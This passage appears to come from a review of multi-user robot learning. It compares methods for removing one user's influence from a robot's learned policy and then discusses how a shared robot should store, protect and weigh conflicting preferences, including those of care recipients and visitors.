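The results depend on how people correct the robot. In a *takeover*, the user drives the robot until the end of the attempt. In a *nudge*, the robot's own action remains part of the recorded correction:

recorded action = (1 − α) · robot's action + α · user's action

The table shows how much of the removed user's influence remained beyond what random variation in training would explain. Zero is ideal. Replay can score slightly below zero because it exactly reproduces the sessions before the user arrived.

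| | Retraining | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery2D, takeovers | 0.15 | −0.09 |
| Delivery2D, nudges (α = 0.3) | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Arm3, takeovers | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Arm3, nudges (α = 0.3) | 0.25 | 0.26 |

With takeovers, replay came as close to the target as training noise allows. Retraining did worse mainly because it lost the order of the sessions. To check this, the researchers had every user correct the original robot, so no correction could depend on anyone else's. Retraining's error stayed the same on Delivery2D and fell by only 26% on Arm3. Replaying the sessions in a random order also made the result worse.

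With nudges, neither method worked. On Delivery2D, retraining removed no more influence than doing nothing, because each logged nudge includes the robot's own action, which earlier users have shaped. Suppose −1 means heading for the low gap and +1 the high one. User A has taught the robot to go low, so its action is −1. User B wants the high gap and nudges the robot with α = 0.3. The log records 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 1 = −0.4, so B's correction still points towards the low gap. Without A, the robot might have steered at 0, and the log would have recorded the same nudge as +0.3. Deleting A's corrections leaves B's −0.4 in the log.

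Relabelling adds the difference B made, +0.6, to the replayed policy's action of 0. The result is +0.6, which is higher than the correct +0.3. In the experiments, relabelling was worse than plain replay at every nudge strength. That is surprising for weak nudges, because in this example +0.6 is closer to +0.3 than −0.4 is. Even perfect labels hardly brought the policy closer to the target, because A had also changed which situations the others saw and corrected.

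Directly editing the network damaged it. On Arm3, gradient ascent cut task success from 76% to 54%. Deleting one user's adapter cut task success to 2%, because the adapters had learned to work together.

### Why deleting the records is not enough

User H's case shows what happens when an operator deletes the stored corrections. The arm succeeded in 33% of attempts with H involved, compared with 60% if H had never taken part. As the other users kept training the robot, it missed the goal less often, because they all corrected that error. Its preference for H's gap lasted longer. The table shows how much more often it used H's gap than a robot trained without H, when all the remaining users preferred the other gap.

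| Further rounds without H | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H's corrections kept in the buffer | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| H's corrections deleted from the buffer | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Deleting H's old corrections makes no difference at first, because the policy's parameters have already changed. Further training removes the habit, but only if it excludes those corrections. This worked because the other users actively opposed H's choice. The same method would not repair nudges that other people recorded while H's habits were shaping the robot's actions.

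An operator may not know whom to remove, either. Replay that left out one user at a time identified H as the most influential of three users in 85% to 95% of runs. With six users who had random preferences, this ranking was no more accurate than counting each person's corrections.

These results come from small networks and perfectly consistent users. One person's influence was also small, at 1 to 1.75 times the difference between two training runs that differ only by chance. Real people would probably mix takeovers and nudges, which would make their influence harder to remove cleanly.

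### Preferences stored outside the policy

Storing each user's preference as an input to the policy avoids most of these problems. If Ana's profile is "speed 0.9, quiet 0.1", she can read, reset or delete it. After deletion, the policy is the same as before she arrived, and Ben's profile is unchanged. A learned user code is harder to read but just as easy to delete.

However, deleting a profile removes everything about Ana only if no network has trained on her data. In PREC, her labels would affect her group's reward model and, through the 5% share, all the others, so the operator would have to retrain all of them to remove her influence. *Who Taught the Robot That?* also advises operators to delete the old log and any checkpoints that reflect a person's data once the replay without that data is finished.

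The preference a robot infers from one person can also depend on another person's settings. Ben may push the robot away only because it is moving fast to suit Ana, so the robot should record how it was moving when he pushed it and use that when inferring his preference.

Making preferences easy to inspect reduces privacy. In *Is it always watching?* (2025), confidentiality was participants' main privacy concern about sharing a social robot with their household. A rule such as "move quietly near the bedroom in the afternoon" could reveal that someone is ill. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) also raises the risk of misuse by domestic abusers. It would be safer to let each person see their own history and show everyone else only the current setting.

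### Who may set a preference?

In a care home, the people who disagree may have very different amounts of power. In *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025) consider a robot that tests how frail an older person is. The caregiver wants to repeat a failed test, but the care recipient doesn't.

The software gives each side's arguments a score between 0 and 1. For each option, it adds the scores of the arguments in favour and subtracts those against, which gives E. Each option starts at 0.5 and ends at

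strength = 0.5 ± 0.5 · E² / (1 + E²)

with a plus sign if E is positive and a minus sign if it is negative. In one example, the caregiver gives two arguments for repeating tests and the care recipient gives one against, each with a score of 0.5. E is 0.5 for repeating, so that option gets 0.6 and the alternative 0.4. Then the person loses their balance. The robot adds an argument about the risk of falling, which has a strength of 0.6 and lowers E to −0.1. Repeating now gets 0.495 and not repeating 0.505, so the robot doesn't repeat the tests.

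Everyone can see which argument decided the outcome, and changing a score requires no retraining. But the scores also determine who has authority. If a designer raised the caregiver's arguments to 0.9 for expertise, repeating the test would score 0.66, and the robot would ask someone who had just lost their balance to try again. A third argument from the caregiver would also reverse the decision. Civit and colleagues warn that weighting arguments by expertise could override the care recipient's autonomy. They calculated examples but did not test the method with users. A person's refusal to do a physical test should arguably be a hard constraint that no number of arguments can outweigh.

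### People who gave no preference

Civit and colleagues' method treats a silent person as indifferent. If the caregiver wants to repeat a test and the care recipient says nothing, the method detects no conflict and the robot repeats the test. But the care recipient may be confused, or may not know that the robot takes requests. In *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, focus group participants doubted whether nursing-home patients can always give informed consent to the use of their data. The same doubt applies when a relative enters a preference for a patient.

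Visitors have even less say, judging by other smart devices. *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) found data-sharing settings for family members in 19 of 49 apps, but none of the apps addressed visitors. According to *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025), when manufacturers mention bystanders in their privacy policies, they typically try to make the device's owner responsible for them but offer the owner almost no practical help.

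A cautious default makes sense around a person who has stated no preference, because an unnecessary detour usually does less harm than an unwelcome close pass. Anyone present could also have the right to ask for more distance, less force or a stop, while only the robot's regular users could ask for less caution, within the limits that apply to everyone. Ana's hurry would then not determine how close the robot passes to her guest. But the guest would also have some power over Ana. If the guest asked for less force while the robot was helping Ana out of a chair, the robot would have to finish supporting her before it complied.
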